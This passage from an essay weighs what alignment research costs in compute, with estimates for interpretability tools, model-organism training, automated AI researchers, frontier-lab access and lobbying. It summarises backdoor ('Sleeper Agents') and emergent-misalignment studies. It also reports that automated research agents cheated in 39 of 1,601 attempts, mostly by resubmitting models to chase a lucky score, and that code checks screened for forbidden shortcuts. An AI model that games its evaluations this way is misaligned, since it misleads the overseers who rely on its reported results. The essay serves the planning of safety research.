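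A charity doesn't have to repeat any of this, because Google published both sets for anyone to use. It would have to pay if it wanted similar tools for a stronger model. At 15% of training compute, a set for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $1.7 million, which even the low-case charity could afford. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the same share would come to $300 million, but an outsider couldn't use the tools without access to the model's internals anyway. (Nobody has shown that the 15% holds for larger models.)

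A donor who pays for an expensive research tool also risks seeing researchers lose interest in it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Developing and testing alignment methods

To test whether a method can find or remove a flaw, researchers often train a model to have that flaw. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code containing security holes, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For a model with 32 billion parameters and examples of about 500 tokens each, one pass through the data takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which costs little more than a dollar. Testing the model and repeating failed attempts would cost more than the training.

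Flaws that arise in a model's main training run are more expensive to study. Suppose a charity wants to know whether leaving descriptions of deception out of the training text makes a model more honest. It would have to train two models from scratch, one with the descriptions and one without. Training the pair at 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens each would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP and cost $84,000.

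AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. Each training run then had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.

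A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero overall if at least one test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that Claude hadn't been told about. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvements for almost every fault. Claude also beat 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which they proposed methods, passing their best idea after 6.4 hours on average.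 The comparison favoured Claude because the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

Chen and colleagues estimate that running one copy of Claude costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. At that rate, running five copies for 48 hours costs $960. The 150 training runs take 75 H200-hours, or about $500 at November's price, so the total for one fault is roughly $1,500, excluding the cost of scoring the models. A small grant to a graduate student could cover that.

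An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cost more. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of Claude's work, including model training. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and Claude reached 0.97 after five more days.

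| Work | Approximate cost in compute |
|---|---|
| One autoencoder for a theory paper | $20 |
| 90 autoencoders on three small models | $200 |
| Automated research on one known fault | $1,500 |
| The weak-teacher study | $18,000 |
| Two small models trained from scratch on different data | $84,000 |
| Gemma Scope | $130,000 plus storage |
| Ten runs like DeepSeek-R1's post-training | $4.3 million |
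| One training run the size of Anthropic's largest in 2026 | $2 billion |

The low-case charity, with $10 million a year for compute, could afford every item in the table except the last. A $100 million budget would pay for many more such experiments but would still fall far short of the cost of a frontier training run.

### Whether results on small models carry over

Experiments on small models are much less useful if their results don't hold for larger ones. Chen and colleagues applied their best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones on which Claude had developed them, and the improvements held. This is encouraging, but most of the original models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the gap between those and a frontier model is far bigger.

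Anthropic tried such a jump in the earlier study, applying one of Claude's best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method relied on the strong model having clear preferences between pairs of answers, and Sonnet's preferences on the company's data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The result shows that a method that scored 0.78 on a model with 4 billion parameters can bring no measurable gain on a commercial one, but a test of one method can't show that small-scale results rarely transfer.

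The August study also included a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. This is not evidence that results transfer from a smaller model to a larger one, because Sonnet 5 made all these attempts on the Opus model itself. Nobody outside Anthropic had that version of Opus, so an outside group could not have done the experiment.

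Small models are enough for some alignment experiments but give misleading results in others. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a secret trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. The behaviour survived best in the largest models, so a test on small ones alone would have made safety training look more effective than it was. The broad harmful behaviour in *Emergent Misalignment* also seemed at first to need fairly large models. A few months later, once researchers knew what to look for, another group used different training examples to produce it in a model with half a billion parameters.

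Testing each method on open-weight models of several sizes makes such surprises less likely, but someone still has to run the final test on a frontier model.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

The view that safety research must use frontier models is most closely associated with Anthropic, which gave four reasons in 2023: some problems may appear only near human level, some methods work only on large models, it wanted to learn how safety changes as models grow, and convincing evidence of danger would have to come from large models.

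The argument about methods has weakened since March 2023, when hardly anyone outside a few companies had a model good enough to debate another or to criticise its own answers. Open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 are now far more capable than any model Anthropic had when it wrote the essay. Researchers can also study how safety changes with size by comparing open models of different sizes.

Evidence that one model is dangerous may not apply to another. If a charity shows that an open-weight model deceives its users, a company can reply that its own model was trained better. Settling the matter means testing the company's model, which requires the company's permission but little compute.

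Problems that appear only near human level are the best remaining reason for working at the frontier. If open models stay four to eight months behind, outsiders will see such a problem that much later than the companies do. This delay would be tolerable for a slow-moving problem but very bad for one that leads to disaster within weeks. Anthropic also admitted in 2023 that research on frontier models can speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. A charity that stays with open models mostly avoids this risk.

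Compute needs may rise even for researchers who never train a large model. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when an AI system works unsupervised for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs. At $4 an hour, 1,000 runs of 48 hours cost $192,000. Researchers would have to repeat these runs for each method they compared, so testing 50 methods would cost $9.6 million.

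Open models and modest budgets are enough for most questions that alignment researchers can ask today. This may be partly because researchers choose questions they can afford to answer.

### Whether the builder of a safe system has to compete

Some people think alignment research matters only if the organisation doing it can also build leading systems. If a charity produced a perfectly safe model that was much weaker than the commercial ones, people would use the commercial ones and the danger would remain. *The Checklist* contains a version of this worry from inside a company: Anthropic could lose its ability to do safety work by running short of compute, botching a major training run or missing an important new technique.

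If this view is right, no charity's budget in the middle case is nearly large enough. Competing would take $12–19 billion a year for research compute at 2026 levels, and more each year after. Even the high-case charity could spend only $2 billion. People who hold this view would therefore do better to work at a frontier lab or try to influence one.

Companies can adopt an alignment method even if its inventor never builds a frontier model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, began partly as alignment research. It spread to nearly every developer because it also made models more useful. A method that makes a model safer but slower or more expensive is harder to spread, since each company fears losing customers to rivals that skip it. A law requiring every company to use such a method would do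 more to spread it than another competitor could, and would cost much less than a frontier lab.

### Using a company's compute and models

A researcher can also work at the frontier without owning chips by joining a company's programme. Chen did the August study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. This access is limited. Anthropic wrote in April that it used open-weight models for all Fellows projects, though both automated-research studies also included a test on a Claude model.

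In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could study a model long before its release and find problems that open-weight models don't yet have. But their main job is to check what the company does, and it is unclear how much compute they will get for their own experiments. The company may also control what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

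OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, saying that the team had struggled for compute, and OpenAI disbanded it. He later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the weak-teacher study.

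The promise was also smaller than it seemed, because it covered only the compute OpenAI already had. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of its current compute will be less than 1% of the total three years later. A better promise would commit a share of each year's compute, allow an outsider to check the amount, and specify who decides how that compute is used.

Still, one per cent of the $19 billion that Anthropic may spend on research compute in 2026 is $190 million, almost twice the compute budget of the middle-case charity. An advocate who persuaded Anthropic to give another one per cent of that compute to alignment would add more compute to the field than most donors could.

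The drawback is that the company can take the compute back, as OpenAI's team discovered. Critics also doubt that researchers inside a company can pursue findings that would delay a product or embarrass its management. Others think this is too cynical, since the heads of the leading companies have publicly acknowledged that AI could cause human extinction. A charity with its own chips can choose its own questions and publish bad news whether or not those executives are sincere. This independence is worth more than access to the newest model for most alignment research, because open models are good enough. Access matters more for checking whether a particular company's system is safe, but the evaluator should at least have money from elsewhere and a written right to publish.

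### Whether donors should pay for compute at all

Some donors would rather not fund compute. One objection is that AI companies already run a lot of alignment experiments, so a charity adds little. A more fundamental objection is that experiments on today's models may not reveal much about a future system that suddenly becomes far more capable. Theoretical work might help more in that case, and it needs almost no compute.

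Others think political work should come first. A post from the newsletter The Counterfactual argues that technical safety advances are optional for companies unless the law requires them, and that a field of a few thousand people can't absorb billions in research funding. It proposes putting billions into media campaigns, lobbying and elections instead. According to the post, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. One year of the middle-case charity's compute budget would pay for lobbying on the industry's scale.

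The comparison is fair, and at present an extra $10 million would probably achieve more in politics than as a second $10 million of chips for the same laboratory. But the post's author still supports some spending on compute, including dedicated computer clusters for safety research. The author also wants to hire senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and they would expect to have chips.

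Automated research also weakens the claim that the field can't use much money. At $22 an hour, the rate in the weak-teacher study, $100 million would run about 520 automated researchers around the clock for a year. It would be hard to know whether their results were right. Agents in both studies sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. That kind of cheating is fairly easy to detect when a test has a clear answer.

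Much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. A donor who pays for hundreds of automated researchers should therefore also pay for people to design the tests and check the results, and those people are scarcer than chips.

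In smaller grants, paying for compute takes little money away from hiring people. A researcher costs $400,000 a year, and another $40,000 would rent one and a half H100s for the year, enough for most of the small experiments described above. If a shortage of chips wastes more than a tenth of the researcher's time, the $40,000 is better spent on compute than on more staff time.
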